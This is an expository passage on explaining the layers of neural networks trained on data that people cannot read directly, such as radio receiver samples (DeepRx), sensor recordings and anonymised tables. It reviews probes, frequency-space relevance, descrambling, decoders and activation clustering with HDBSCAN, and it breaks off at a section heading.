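# Explaining the layers of a neural network when its data have no intuitive meaning

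## What a layer explanation is, and what is lost when the data cannot be read

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Developers can inspect every weight and still not know what the network has learned, since a single prediction can take billions of arithmetic operations. Interpretability research tries to describe what a network, or some part of it, has learned. Most of its methods come from work on photographs and text, where a researcher can look at an example and see what it shows. But networks also process radio signals, sensor recordings, molecular measurements and tables whose column names have been removed for privacy. Such data are non-semantic, meaning that a person can learn little or nothing by looking at the raw values, so an explanation that consists of examples explains very little.

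### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each of its units combines them into a new number, the unit's activation. For example, a layer might have two input values and three units. The first unit subtracts the second value from the first and outputs zero if the result is negative. The second unit subtracts the first value from the second and also outputs zero if the result is negative. The third adds the two values and divides the sum by ten.

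| Input | Raw values | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 1, 0, 0.3 |
| B | 9, 8 | 1, 0, 1.7 |
| C | 2, 4 | 0, 2, 0.6 |

The raw values of A are much closer to C (a straight-line distance of 3.0) than to B (9.9). But in the activations, A is closer to B (1.4) than to C (2.3). This example is small enough to show that the layer treats A and B alike because in both, the first value exceeds the second by one. If the two values are the temperatures inside and outside a house, a developer can say that the layer separates "warmer inside" from "warmer outside". If nobody knows what the columns measure, the developer can still follow the arithmetic but learns nothing about houses.

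Two definitions of interpretability differ on whether it depends on people understanding the data. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines the term without reference to data or domain knowledge, so Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether its constant has the measured value or is set to 1. On that view, the three units above are interpretable whether or not the columns have names. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) quotes an older definition by Gilpin and colleagues, "the ability to explain or present in terms understandable to a human being", and adds an argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability is always for a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people a system affects. A developer who has to repair a network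 needs interpretability in this second sense, which non-semantic data put at risk.

Real layers are larger. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, each unit repeats the same small calculation at every position of the input and outputs a grid of numbers. A developer also can't safely examine the units one at a time. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, individual neurons often represent several concepts at once, and a layer can also carry information in a combination of units that no single unit reveals.

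A layer explanation describes what the units of a layer together respond to. It differs from the more common kind of explanation, which traces an output back to the parts of the input that produced it. *REACH* (2026), a study of networks that estimate radio channels (the path a radio signal takes and its effect on the signal), makes the same distinction. Earlier work in that field traced the estimate back to input values, but did not show how the network represents the channel internally, or whether it uses one representation for all propagation conditions or several.

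### Instance, group and pattern explanations

An instance explanation describes how a layer treats one input. For input A above, the first unit is active and the second is silent because the first value is larger. A group explanation covers a set of inputs that the layer treats alike, such as A and B, and states what they share that the other inputs lack. A pattern explanation starts from the units. For example, the first and third units are active together, and for positive inputs this happens exactly when the first value exceeds the second.

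Authors use the word "pattern" in conflicting ways. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, call a group of inputs with similar activations across a layer a "neural activation pattern", and contrast their method with earlier work that clusters neurons. Vu, in *Learned layer-level concepts in the machine learning model on the physical layer*, a master's thesis on a neural radio receiver, uses the term in the same way. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, look instead for "motifs" of hidden neurons that contribute jointly to an output, which is much closer to a pattern explanation as this section defines it. "Channel" is also ambiguous in the radio literature, where it can mean either the path of the signal or one unit of a convolutional layer.

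Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) draw a further distinction in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. For them, a cluster is only a mathematical grouping. It counts as a neural activation pattern if it reflects a feature the network has learned, and as a concept if a person can also interpret it. An algorithm can find the cluster by itself, but a person has to interpret it, and with photographs this happens so fast that it is easy to miss.

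### The step that the viewer supplies

Bäuerle and colleagues applied their method to a small network that reads handwritten digits. In the first convolutional layer, the method found separate groups of left-leaning, upright and right-leaning 1s. It had grouped the images only by the similarity of their activations, and a person who looked at them noticed the slant. The researchers acknowledge that their groups "still require human interpretation", though the eight practitioners they asked to name some of the groups mostly agreed.

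Their most useful finding depends entirely on this step. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, they found a group of pictures of people holding fish. In the final layer, some of the groups for fish species also contained only fish in somebody's hands and none under water. They then checked the training photographs of one species, the tench, and almost all of them show a person with a catch. The network may therefore have learned the surroundings of a fish instead of the fish itself. This is only a suspicion, but the training data do contain few photographs of tench without people, so a developer can see which photographs to add.

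The viewer may be wrong. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that people can agree on a concept that does not reflect what the network responds to. Still, a viewer of photographs has a first guess to test. When the data cannot be read, the same procedure still returns a list of inputs with similar activations, but the viewer has no first guess about what they share.

### Three kinds of data, and three reasons why nobody sees anything

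Received radio samples are the hardest case. Each sample is a complex number, a pair of values that records the strength and phase of the wave. In a simple model, the received value is y = Hx + n, where x is the symbol the transmitter sent, H is the effect of the radio channel and n is noise. Even without noise, a received value of 1 + i could have come from the symbol 1 + i through a channel that changed nothing, or from the symbol 1 − i through a channel that shifted the phase by a quarter of a cycle. The symbols also encode bits that look random, and in simulated training data they are random. A viewer who compares a hundred such recordings side by side cannot see what they have in common.

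A multivariate sensor trace looks more promising. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) deals with magnetoencephalography, in which sensors around the head record the brain's magnetic field. Each input is a matrix with one row per sensor and one column per moment. When it is plotted, most developers of neural networks see only a tangle of lines, but a neuroscientist may recognise a rhythm or an artefact.

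In a table with anonymised columns, readers can see every value but can't tell what any of them means. Rezaei and Liu (2024) note in *Explanation Space* that for images and tables, a method can project the importance of each input feature directly onto the input. For tables, this gives an explanation such as "income mattered most" only if the columns are named. If they are anonymised, the result is "column 17 mattered most", which readers can interpret only if they have a key to the columns.

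These cases fail for different reasons, and the reason determines what a developer can do. When nobody can read the raw data, as with the radio samples, the meaning has to come from recorded facts about how each input arose. A simulator can supply such facts for radio signals, but for the anonymised table they may exist only in the files of whoever removed the names.

In other cases, specialists can read data that developers cannot. The right expert can interpret a set of brain recordings or electrocardiograms with similar activations much as anyone can interpret a set of photographs, so the solution is to involve the expert or use the expert's vocabulary.

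Some data become readable after a transformation. Rezaei and Liu show this with FordA, a public set of sensor recordings. When they marked which moments of a recording had influenced a classifier, the result was hard to follow, but only a few frequencies stood out when they expressed the same recording as a sum of frequencies.

A transformation that makes the data readable may not always exist. The receiver network discussed below takes radio samples after a Fourier transform, and the numbers are no easier to read. The network's computation may also be hard to interpret. According to *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, signal processing networks perform abstract mathematical transformations that do not reduce to features or concepts. The paper's procedure for making the inner signals readable rests on the assumption that a readable form exists.

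In *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed explainable AI for wireless systems and found that most work applies techniques from vision or language without adapting them. They argue that an explanation helps a network operator only once someone has translated it into radio terms, such as channel quality.

### DeepRx, a receiver made of one network

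DeepRx, a convolutional network that Honkala, Korpi and Huttunen introduced in *DeepRx* (2020), is a well-documented example of the radio case. It does in one network what a conventional receiver does in several steps. The conventional receiver first compares the received pilots, which are symbols the transmitter inserts at agreed positions, with their known transmitted values. From this it estimates the radio channel at the pilots and interpolates to the positions in between. It then undoes the channel's estimated effect (equalisation) and converts the repaired symbols into bits (demapping).

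The signal occupies a grid. In the version that Tuononen and colleagues clustered, one input covers 14 time steps and 192 narrow frequency bands, or subcarriers, which makes 2,688 positions. At each position the network receives five complex numbers: a sample from each of two antennas, the pilot symbol if there is one, and a rough estimate of the radio channel for each antenna, which is also available only at the pilots. Five complex numbers are ten real numbers, so the whole input has 26,880. The layer named B1-PRE, early in the second half of the network, is larger still, with 64 units that each cover the full grid, or 172,032 activations.

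The network outputs a log-likelihood ratio for every bit. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the bit was 0 to the probability that it was 1. A value of zero means that the network assigns 0 and 1 equal probability, and a value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of a 0. A separate decoder uses these values to correct errors.

No person has to label DeepRx's training data, because the transmitted bits serve as the correct answers. But these labels make the layers harder to interpret, because they are random bits and don't suggest what a layer might be sorting by, as ImageNet labels like "tench" do.

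Three quantities describe the conditions behind each input. Radio engineers already use them to design and judge receivers, as Tuononen, Korpi and Hautamäki (2024) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Network-Based Receiver Under Varying Signal-To-Noise Ratios*. One is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, usually given in decibels. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. The SNR in the training data ranges from −10 to 25 dB.

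Delay spread measures how far apart in time copies of a signal arrive when they take different routes, for example by reflecting off a building. A delay of 300 nanoseconds, the top of the training range, corresponds to a detour of about 90 metres. A large delay spread makes the radio channel vary from one subcarrier to the next. User speed makes the channel vary from one time step to the next, because motion shifts the frequency of the wave (the Doppler shift). Honkala and colleagues equate a shift of 500 Hz, the largest in their simulations, with a user speed of roughly 135 km/h.

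The DeepRx researchers also wondered what the network had learned, since it could match a conventional receiver that had full knowledge of the radio channel, even with pilots in only one of the 14 time steps. One worry was that DeepRx exploited some flaw shared by the simulated radio channels. They retrained it on an unrelated artificial model and tested it on the standard ones. With the same sparse pilots, it still made about a tenth as many bit errors as the practical conventional receiver. This is good evidence that DeepRx did not rely on such a flaw, but it does not show what any layer responds to.

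### What developers want from an explanation

Tuononen and colleagues say that developers want to interpret a network so they can troubleshoot and improve it. The fish photographs illustrate both purposes. As a group, they revealed a possible fault, and their content showed which data were missing.

In *Targeted Fine-Tuning of DNN-Based Receivers via Influence Functions*, Tuononen, Penttinen and Hautamäki (2025) identified the inputs on which DeepRx, a neural-network radio receiver, performed worst relative to a benchmark receiver given perfect information about the radio channel. For each input, they estimated how the error would change if a given training example counted for slightly more, then briefly retrained the network on examples from the fifty most helpful. For the worst case, this closed 47.8% of the gap to the benchmark, compared with 13.9% for random examples. The advantage over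 random examples disappeared when they tried to improve performance on several inputs at once.

So a developer can improve the receiver somewhat without understanding the fault. But the fifty helpful examples are again grids that nobody can read, so the developer cannot tell from them whether to simulate faster users, longer delays or weaker signals. The authors leave the link between influential examples and such physical effects to future work.

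Developers also need to know when a network is working outside the range of its training data. Tuononen and colleagues built such a test for DeepRx using a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, which is realistic but more than three times the training maximum. A person would notice an X-ray among holiday pictures, but nobody can see from the samples that this input is unusual. Software can raise an alarm by checking whether the activations resemble familiar ones, even if it can't describe what is wrong. But to decide which conditions to simulate next, an engineer needs to know that the delay spread is long, not just that the activations are unfamiliar.

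## Choosing the terms in which an explanation is stated

A descriptor is a quantity with a known meaning and a value for every input. For example, an engineer can use software to find that a group of radio inputs has a long delay spread only if each input comes with a value for its delay spread. Developers choose descriptors before they examine a layer, and the choice limits what they can find there. Some descriptors come from records of how the data arose, and others from calculations on the raw values. Developers can also convert the data into a form that specialists already read, such as frequencies, and state the explanation in that form.

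### Parameters recorded with the data

Simulated data come with the most complete records. Tuononen and colleagues used a simulator for DeepRx, the neural radio receiver. For each input, the simulator picks a random SNR, delay spread and Doppler shift, applies a model of the radio channel, and inserts pilots in one or two of the 14 time steps. Developers only have to save these values, not interpret the samples. For signals recorded over the air, nobody sets the values, so engineers have to estimate them.

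Even a complete record cannot help explain how a layer responds to a property that never varies. Every input in that study used the same modulation scheme, 16-QAM, which packs four bits into each symbol, so the data cannot be used to learn how a layer responds to a change of modulation. Inputs with clearly different recorded delay spreads may also be hard to tell apart from their samples. The delay spreads run from 10 to 300 nanoseconds, but the simulated signals occupy 5.76 MHz of bandwidth, and a receiver can separate two copies of such a signal only if they arrive at least 174 nanoseconds apart (one divided by the bandwidth).

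### Statistics computed from the raw input

Without such records, developers can calculate descriptors from the input itself. *TSXplain* (Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2019) does this for a network that flags anomalies in sensor readings. To measure lumpiness, it divides a series into blocks, computes the variance within each block, and then computes the variance of those variances, which is high when a series is calm in some stretches and erratic in others. It also calculates level shift, which is the largest difference between the averages of two neighbouring blocks, the number of peaks, and the share of points unusually far from the mean.

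To connect these numbers to the network, the program uses gradients to find the points in the series that most influence the output. Hand-written rules then turn the influential points and the statistics into a sentence that names the anomalous sensor and describes its readings. To check the explanation, the program replaces the points it names with a straight line and runs the network again. If the output changes from "anomalous" to "normal", the program marks the explanation as reliable.

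Seven experts and six novices judged explanations for 20 synthetic series of pressure, torque and temperature readings. They mostly found the explanations relevant and correct, but judged them insufficient about a fifth of the time. The survey shows that readers could follow the sentences, which is an improvement over a plot of gradients. But the masking check tests only whether the named points matter, not whether the network responds to lumpiness or level shift, so these terms may describe the series without describing the network.

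Computing statistics also takes little knowledge of the data, but the results can be ambiguous. For example, the standard deviation of received radio samples grows with the power of both the signal and the noise. A developer could compute it for every DeepRx input and still be unable to tell a strong signal from a noisy one.

### Carrying relevance back to frequencies

Specialists often read signals as frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, strength and starting point, and the inverse transform adds the waves up to recover the series exactly. But a network trained on values over time accepts only such values as input. Developers could train a second network on frequencies, but explaining that network would not explain the first.

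Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solve this without any retraining. They place two steps in front of the trained network *f*. The first step, *T*, converts the input *x* into frequencies, and the second converts it back:

f(x) = f(T⁻¹(T(x)))

The two steps cancel out, so the network's output stays the same for every input. Between the steps, the input is a list of frequencies, so a developer can ask how much each one contributed to the output.

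To answer that question, they mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). This method starts from the network's output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, and the shares add up to the original score. The inverse Fourier transform is simply one more layer to pass through. Suppose that the value at time *n* is xₙ, that LRP has given it the relevance Rₙ, and that frequency *k* contributes the amount cₖₙ to xₙ. The relevance of frequency *k* is then

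Rₖ = Σₙ (cₖₙ / xₙ) · Rₙ

For example, suppose a network takes a series of two values and subtracts the second from the first. If the input is 3, 1, the output is 2. The relevance of the two moments is 3 and −1, which suggests that the first moment matters most. The Fourier transform splits the same input into a constant part (2, 2) and an alternating part (1, −1). The constant part receives a relevance of (2/3) × 3 + (2/1) × (−1) = 0, and the alternating part receives (1/3) × 3 + (−1/1) × (−1) = 2. The output depends only on the change between the two moments, not on their overall level, which the relevance over time did not make clear.

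Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on artificial signals for which they knew the right answer. A network had to detect which of four frequencies were present, and was right 99.9% of the time. With the inspection layer, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80% when the signals contained strong noise. When relevance was assigned to points in time instead, it was spread almost evenly across the signal.

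The method also exposed a fault that the researchers had planted. They added noise to recordings of the spoken word "zero" and trained a network to recognise digits. The network then classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the speaker had said. This was only faintly visible in the relevance over time, in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency view, relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

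Vielhaben and colleagues found a less expected problem in a network that sorts heartbeats into five classes with 95.3% accuracy. For 44.3% of the test recordings, the most relevant "frequency" was zero, which represents the signal's mean. They conclude that the network relies on a shortcut, since cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the beat instead. The evidence for this is weaker than for the planted noise. Their calculation treats a value of zero as the absence of a signal, so a recording well above zero has a large mean component, which may be assigned high relevance only because it is large.

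Frequencies don't show when something happens. A short-time Fourier transform recovers some of the timing by analysing the signal in successive windows, but short windows blur the frequencies. In the artificial test, windows a tenth as long as the signal cut the share of correctly placed relevance from 94% to 36%. When data come from several sensors, developers can apply the method to each sensor separately, but it cannot show that the network responds to a relation between two of them.

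### Five explanation spaces

Rezaei and Liu extend the same construction to other transformations. If *M* is the trained network and *F* is any transformation with an exact inverse, then M′(z) = M(F⁻¹(z)) is a network that accepts transformed data *z* and gives the same outputs as *M* does for the original data. Existing explanation methods work directly on M′. Rezaei and Liu call each choice of *F* an explanation space and propose five.

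| Space | What one value stands for | Data it suits | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One wave across the whole series | Vibrations, steady tones | Hides when an event occurs |
| Time/frequency | One wave within one window | Speech | Sharper timing means blurrier frequencies |
| Min-zero | Height above the lowest value in the series | Power consumption, event counts | Needs an extra entry for the lowest value |
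| Difference | Change since the previous moment | Heartbeats, movement, drifting series | Hides the overall level |
| Decomposition | One moment of a trend, a cycle or another component | Long series with trends and cycles | Tested only on synthetic data |

In the min-zero space, a series is shifted so that its lowest value is zero. Many explanation methods treat zero as the absence of a feature, but developers usually rescale a series so that its mean is zero, which gives a switched-off appliance a negative value. The methods then treat this value as a feature and assign importance to stretches where nothing happened. The shift removes these errors, and Rezaei and Liu make it reversible by storing the original lowest value in an extra entry. They ignore the importance of that entry, since changing it changes the whole series and most methods would therefore rate it very highly.

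The difference space helps when a small but decisive shape sits on top of a large drift. On such synthetic data, an explanation method that failed completely in the time domain located the shape when given the differences. The decomposition space needs a correction because its inverse transformation adds the components together, so gradient-based methods give each component much the same importance. Rezaei and Liu therefore hide each component in turn, measure how far the network's confidence drops, and scale the component's importance to match.

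Vielhaben and colleagues describe the inspection layer as compatible with methods other than LRP, and they ran it with three of them, including Integrated Gradients. Rezaei and Liu mistakenly say that the layer works only with LRP, and they present their own approach as more general. The two proposals are the same construction for the Fourier transform. Rezaei and Liu add the other spaces and suggest that software could choose a space automatically by picking the one with the sparsest explanation, in which only a few values matter.

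This is risky because the choice of measure decides which explanation the developer sees. In their own results for a recording of an electrical device, the frequency space is slightly simpler than the time space by Shannon entropy, a common measure of complexity (3.35 against 3.50), but time is the better choice by the sparsity measure they propose. They also say that someone familiar with the data should judge whether a space is suitable.

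Requiring the transformation to be reversible guarantees that the network's output does not change, but it rules out many useful descriptors. For example, many different radio inputs have an SNR of 10 dB, so the samples cannot be recovered from the SNR, and the requirement excludes SNR as an explanation space. A reversible transformation also keeps everything that makes the samples hard to read, including the random bits.

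### Making a layer's own signals readable

Inspection layers translate the input. Descrambling does something similar to the signals that pass from one layer to the next. Training does not put the units of a fully connected layer in any particular order. If a layer computed a smooth wave, the wave's successive values might be scattered across the units or mixed together, and a plot of the activations would look like noise.

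In *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, Amey and three colleagues insert a matrix **P** and its inverse into the network. The two cancel out, so the output does not change. They then search for the **P** that makes the layer's signals as smooth as possible across all the training inputs at once. They measure roughness by the sum of the squared second derivatives, which is large for a jagged line and zero for a straight one. They restrict **P** to rotations, because otherwise multiplying every signal by zero would be the easiest way to make it smooth.

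The procedure assumes that a readable form exists, and it also needs a person who can define that form numerically. Smoothness is a sensible definition for signals that vary over time. For a network that filters sound, the preprint of the same paper instead suggests making the layer's output as similar as possible to its input. There is no obvious definition for an anonymised table, because its columns have no natural order in which values could be smooth. In DeepRx, the radio channel varies smoothly across the grid but the data symbols jump at random, so smoothness would suit only a layer that had already separated the two.

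Amey and colleagues tested the method on DEERNet, a small network that estimates the distances between two magnetic tags on a molecule from a noisy measurement over time. Before descrambling, the first layer's weights had no visible structure. Afterwards, the researchers could identify a filter that removes high-frequency noise, another that removes the constant background, and a rescaling of the frequencies that matches the physics of the measurement. The second layer converts fast oscillations into short distances and slow ones into long distances.

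The waves that a developer sees in a descrambled layer may be a product of the method. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, derived the exact matrix that the smoothness criterion selects. This matrix assigns the direction in which the layer's signals vary most to the smoothest available wave, the next direction to the next smoothest wave, and so on. If the incoming signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, the descrambled layer will always produce a sum of such waves. The layer determines how strong each wave is and which inputs trigger it, but the wave shapes come from the criterion.

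There is good evidence that this did not happen with the main findings on DEERNet. Amey and colleagues built a replacement for the network from standard filters and a matrix that converts time into distance. It performed about as well as the network, although they sometimes had to adjust the filters. They also obtained the same interpretation for 100 separately trained networks, but this is weaker evidence because they applied the same criterion to all of them. Sule and colleagues recovered the background filter by a different calculation and found that alternative solutions gave nearly the same explanation. Once the researchers understood the network, they no longer needed it, which the preprint calls ironic.

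### Decoding a layer back into the input

Another way to make activations readable is to turn them back into something that resembles the input. *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2020) proposes ClaDec, a method that freezes a trained image classifier and trains a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the original image from one layer's activations. Details that the layer has discarded will be missing or blurred in the reconstruction.

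The decoder could also cause a blurred detail. To separate the two causes, Schneider and Vlachos take a reference network with the same architecture and train all of it to reconstruct images. If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may be unable to reproduce it, but if it is missing only from ClaDec's, it was probably lost in the classifier. With small pictures of clothing, the reference network kept the grey tones of a handbag but ClaDec did not, which suggests that the classifier does not rely on them. The reconstruction of a sandal that the classifier got wrong gradually turned into a sneaker from one layer to the next.

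The decoder can also have a second goal, producing images that the classifier assigns to the right class. A setting between 0 and 1 balances the two goals. Higher values bring the reconstruction closer to what the classifier responds to, but at 1 resemblance to the original no longer counts, and people cannot recognise the images. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), a longer version of the work, Schneider and Vlachos found that even non-experts could name features that a classifier had kept or discarded.

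All of this depends on a viewer who can read the input. Schneider and Vlachos assume that people are familiar with the training data, and they measure interpretability by how closely a reconstruction matches the original. By that measure, a perfect copy of DeepRx's 26,880 input numbers would be highly interpretable, though nobody could learn anything from it. Decoding might help with sensor recordings that become readable after a Fourier transform, since a developer could transform the reconstruction too. It doesn't help with raw radio samples, because the reconstruction is as unreadable as the input.

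Developers can still measure how accurately a decoder recovers the input, even if they don't look at the result. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses decoders in this way. The measurement shows how much of the input remains in a layer, but not what the remaining information means.

### Checking that a layer carries a descriptor

If the decoder predicts a descriptor instead of the whole input, its output is readable by design. A model of this kind is called a probe. The simplest version is linear. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it, a linear probe computes

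ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* and *b* are values that the probe learns, and *g* converts the result into the required form, such as a class. For a quantity like SNR, *g* can leave the result unchanged. The developer trains the probe on inputs with known descriptors and tests it on new ones. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the descriptor.

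Tuononen and colleagues trained probes to predict the SNR from DeepRx's activations. The middle layers gave the best predictions. Within the layer B1-PRE, two of the 64 units, 46 and 57, gave much worse predictions than the others. They suggest that developers might be able to remove these two units without harming the receiver, but they report no test of this. These results are averages, and the error varied greatly between inputs. When they probed single units, about 31% of the test inputs accounted for more than 80% of the error.

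A later study by the same group applied the same method to delay spread and user speed, but the probes failed. Their fit to the training data kept improving while their predictions on new data did not, and the delay-spread probes mostly predicted values near the average. The researchers conclude that the activations probably do not contain these quantities in a directly usable form. For delay spread, one likely reason is the limited bandwidth. Conventional methods estimate speed from tens of transmission slots, whereas DeepRx receives only one, lasting half a millisecond.

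However, a failed probe is only weak evidence that information is absent, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out in a review of the method. In the SNR experiments, for example, Tuononen and colleagues computed a standard statistical estimate of the information shared by the activations and the SNR, as a baseline for the probes. The estimate was at or near zero, even though the probes could predict the SNR from the same network.

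A probe's success is also hard to interpret, because a powerful probe may compute the property itself. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer the simplest model, so that a good prediction can be attributed to the layer, while others prefer the strongest, because a weak probe may miss information that is present. The DeepRx probe is a powerful one, with four blocks of convolutional layers followed by four fully connected layers. A network of that size might be able to estimate the SNR from the raw samples, so its success does not show that DeepRx has made the SNR any easier to extract.

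Developers can settle some of this by training the same probe on the raw input to see whether it does better on the layer. They can also shuffle the descriptor values among the inputs to see how well the probe can fit data that contain no real relationship. For radio data, they can also test the probe on channels left out of training, because a probe that succeeds only on familiar channels may have learned to recognise them. *ALF* (2026), a study of wireless signal generation, tests its probes for SNR and delay spread on both familiar and left-out channels.

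Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the descriptor. In the three-unit layer from the previous section, a probe can recover the sum of the two input values exactly by multiplying the third unit's activation by ten. But if the next layer gives the third unit a weight of zero, the sum has no effect on the output.

This also happens in trained networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial language data in which one property was random noise and could not help with the task. Probes still predicted that property well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of it, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information. To learn whether a network uses a descriptor, developers have to change the activations and observe the output, as a later section discusses.

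### Concepts missing from the list

A probe can detect only the descriptor it was trained to predict, and any explanation stated in chosen terms has the same limit. Tuononen and colleagues similarly object that methods relying on sets of concepts may miss patterns that extend across a whole layer. Their own probes covered SNR, delay spread and user speed. The simulator varied the number of pilots, but none of those probes would reveal that a layer sorted its inputs by whether the pilots occupied one time step or two. Xiao and colleagues list further terms that matter to network operators, such as the state of the antenna beams and the rules of the communication protocol.

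Developers may not notice that a concept is missing from their list. In recordings from a real wireless network, fast users might mostly be in cars on open roads, where few buildings reflect the signal. A layer that responded to the lack of reflections would then appear to respond to speed, and a developer whose list included speed but not reflections would accept a plausible but wrong explanation. Annotation databases and language models can supply longer lists of concepts, but their labels also introduce errors. With simulated data, developers can save every value the simulator sets, even those that seem unimportant, because they may not be able to recover these values from the samples later.

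## Grouping inputs by how a layer responds to them

Developers can group the inputs by a descriptor and then look at how the layer responds to each group, or they can use an algorithm to group the inputs by their activations and then look for what the inputs in each group have in common.

Krug and colleagues took the first approach with networks that recognise speech. Their "neuron activation profile" is a layer's typical response to a group of inputs chosen by the researcher, such as all the recordings of one speech sound. With DeepRx, a developer could average a layer's activations over all inputs with an SNR below 0 dB, do the same for inputs above 15 dB, and compare both averages with the average over all the inputs examined (the background set).

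Groups defined by the developer have a meaning from the start, which is a considerable advantage when nobody can read the data. But the layer may not divide the inputs where the developer does. The average responses below and above 0 dB will differ even if the layer's response changes smoothly through 0 dB. An average can also hide a division within a group. If a unit outputs 0 for half of the group and 2 for the other half, the profile shows 1, even though no input produced that value.

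Bäuerle and colleagues took the second approach. Their "neural activation patterns" share the abbreviation NAP with Krug's profiles. The algorithm uses neither labels nor descriptors, so it can find groups that nobody thought to look for. However, a concept that is missing from the inputs cannot form a group, even if the network has learned it, and a different sample of inputs can produce different groups.

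### Summarising each feature map

To extract these patterns, a developer runs the inputs through the trained network and records the activations of one layer. In a convolutional layer, each unit's activations form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Two photographs of the same animal can have very different feature maps simply because the animal stands in a different corner of each. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore replace each feature map with one or two numbers that do not depend on position.

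The four summaries compared were the maximum, the minimum and maximum together, the mean, and the mean with the standard deviation. In an early layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, the maximum grouped pictures that had an artificial white background with pictures that merely contained something white. The mean separated the two kinds of picture but spread those with white backgrounds over three groups. The mean with the standard deviation put most of the white-background pictures in one group. The mean generally produced the most groups, and the method found fewer groups without a summary.

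Summaries also make the calculation much smaller. In DeepRx's layer B1-PRE, taking the mean reduces 172,032 activations per input to 64. But position has a different meaning in a radio signal than in a photograph, because user speed and delay spread affect how the signal changes across the grid. Averaging a feature map discards the order of its values, so it preserves information about speed only if some unit's average activation depends on speed.

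### Putting the units on one scale

One unit may output values up to 1 and another values up to 10, but the size of a unit's output does not show how much it matters, because the next layer can multiply small values by a large weight. Bäuerle and colleagues therefore divide each unit's activations by the largest absolute value it reaches on any input. They subtract nothing, so that zero still means a feature is absent.

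| Input | Unit A | Unit B | A, scaled | B, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The method compares inputs by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Before scaling, inputs 1 and 3 are 8.04 apart, and unit A accounts for 1% of the squared distance. After scaling, they are 1.13 apart, and each unit accounts for half.

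In this table, inputs 1 and 2 form one pair and inputs 3 and 4 another, with or without scaling, because both units divide the inputs in the same way. Scaling makes a difference when the units divide the inputs differently. Suppose a fifth input produces 1.0 in unit A and 6 in unit B. Without scaling, its nearest neighbour is input 4, at a distance of 3.1, even though unit A responds to the two inputs very differently. With scaling, it is input 1, at a distance of 0.41.

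Dividing by the maximum lets a single extreme input set the scale. If one more input drove unit B to 100, the scaled values in the last column would shrink to between 0.01 and 0.10, and unit B would hardly affect the groups.

### How HDBSCAN forms groups

The next step is to find inputs that lie close together. K-means, the best-known clustering algorithm, needs the number of groups in advance, but nobody knows how many concepts a layer has learned. DBSCAN finds regions where inputs are densely packed, but the user has to specify how dense, and the right value differs between networks and data sets. Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version of DBSCAN that in effect tries every density. It also leaves inputs unclustered if they don't belong to any dense region.

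HDBSCAN first measures how isolated each input is by its distance to, for example, its fifth-nearest neighbour. It then replaces the distance between two inputs with the largest of their actual distance and their two isolation values. This moves stray inputs further from everything else. Next, the algorithm joins all the inputs into one tree with the shortest possible links, then removes the links one by one, longest first, which splits the tree into pieces. A piece counts as a group if it has a minimum number of inputs, and the algorithm discards inputs that break off in smaller pieces.

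A simple example has ten inputs on a line, at 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 6.0, 6.3, 6.6 and 12.0, with a minimum group size of three. It uses plain distances and ignores the correction for isolation. The longest link, 5.4, breaks first, which leaves the last input alone and unclustered. The 4.4 link breaks next and separates the first six inputs from the other three. Then the 0.4 link breaks, and the six divide into two groups of three. The remaining links are all 0.3, and when they break, no groups are left.

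HDBSCAN has now found a group of six and the two groups of three inside it, and can keep either the six or the two threes. The "leaf" rule takes the smallest groups in the hierarchy, which here gives three groups of three. The "excess of mass" rule favors groups that survive over a wide range of densities, where density is one divided by the link length. The group of six exists from a density of 1/4.4 = 0.23 to 1/0.4 = 2.5 and has six members, so it scores 6 × (2.5 − 0.23) = 13.6. The two groups of three inside it each score 3 × (3.33 − 2.5) = 2.5. Their total of 5 is less than 13.6, so the rule keeps the group of six.

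Bäuerle and colleagues used the leaf rule with a minimum group size of five because people find small, uniform groups of pictures easier to recognise. HDBSCAN gives each group a persistence score, which is near 1 if the group appears at almost every density and near 0 if it appears at very few. Their viewing tool shows the most persistent groups first.

### Comparing whole distributions

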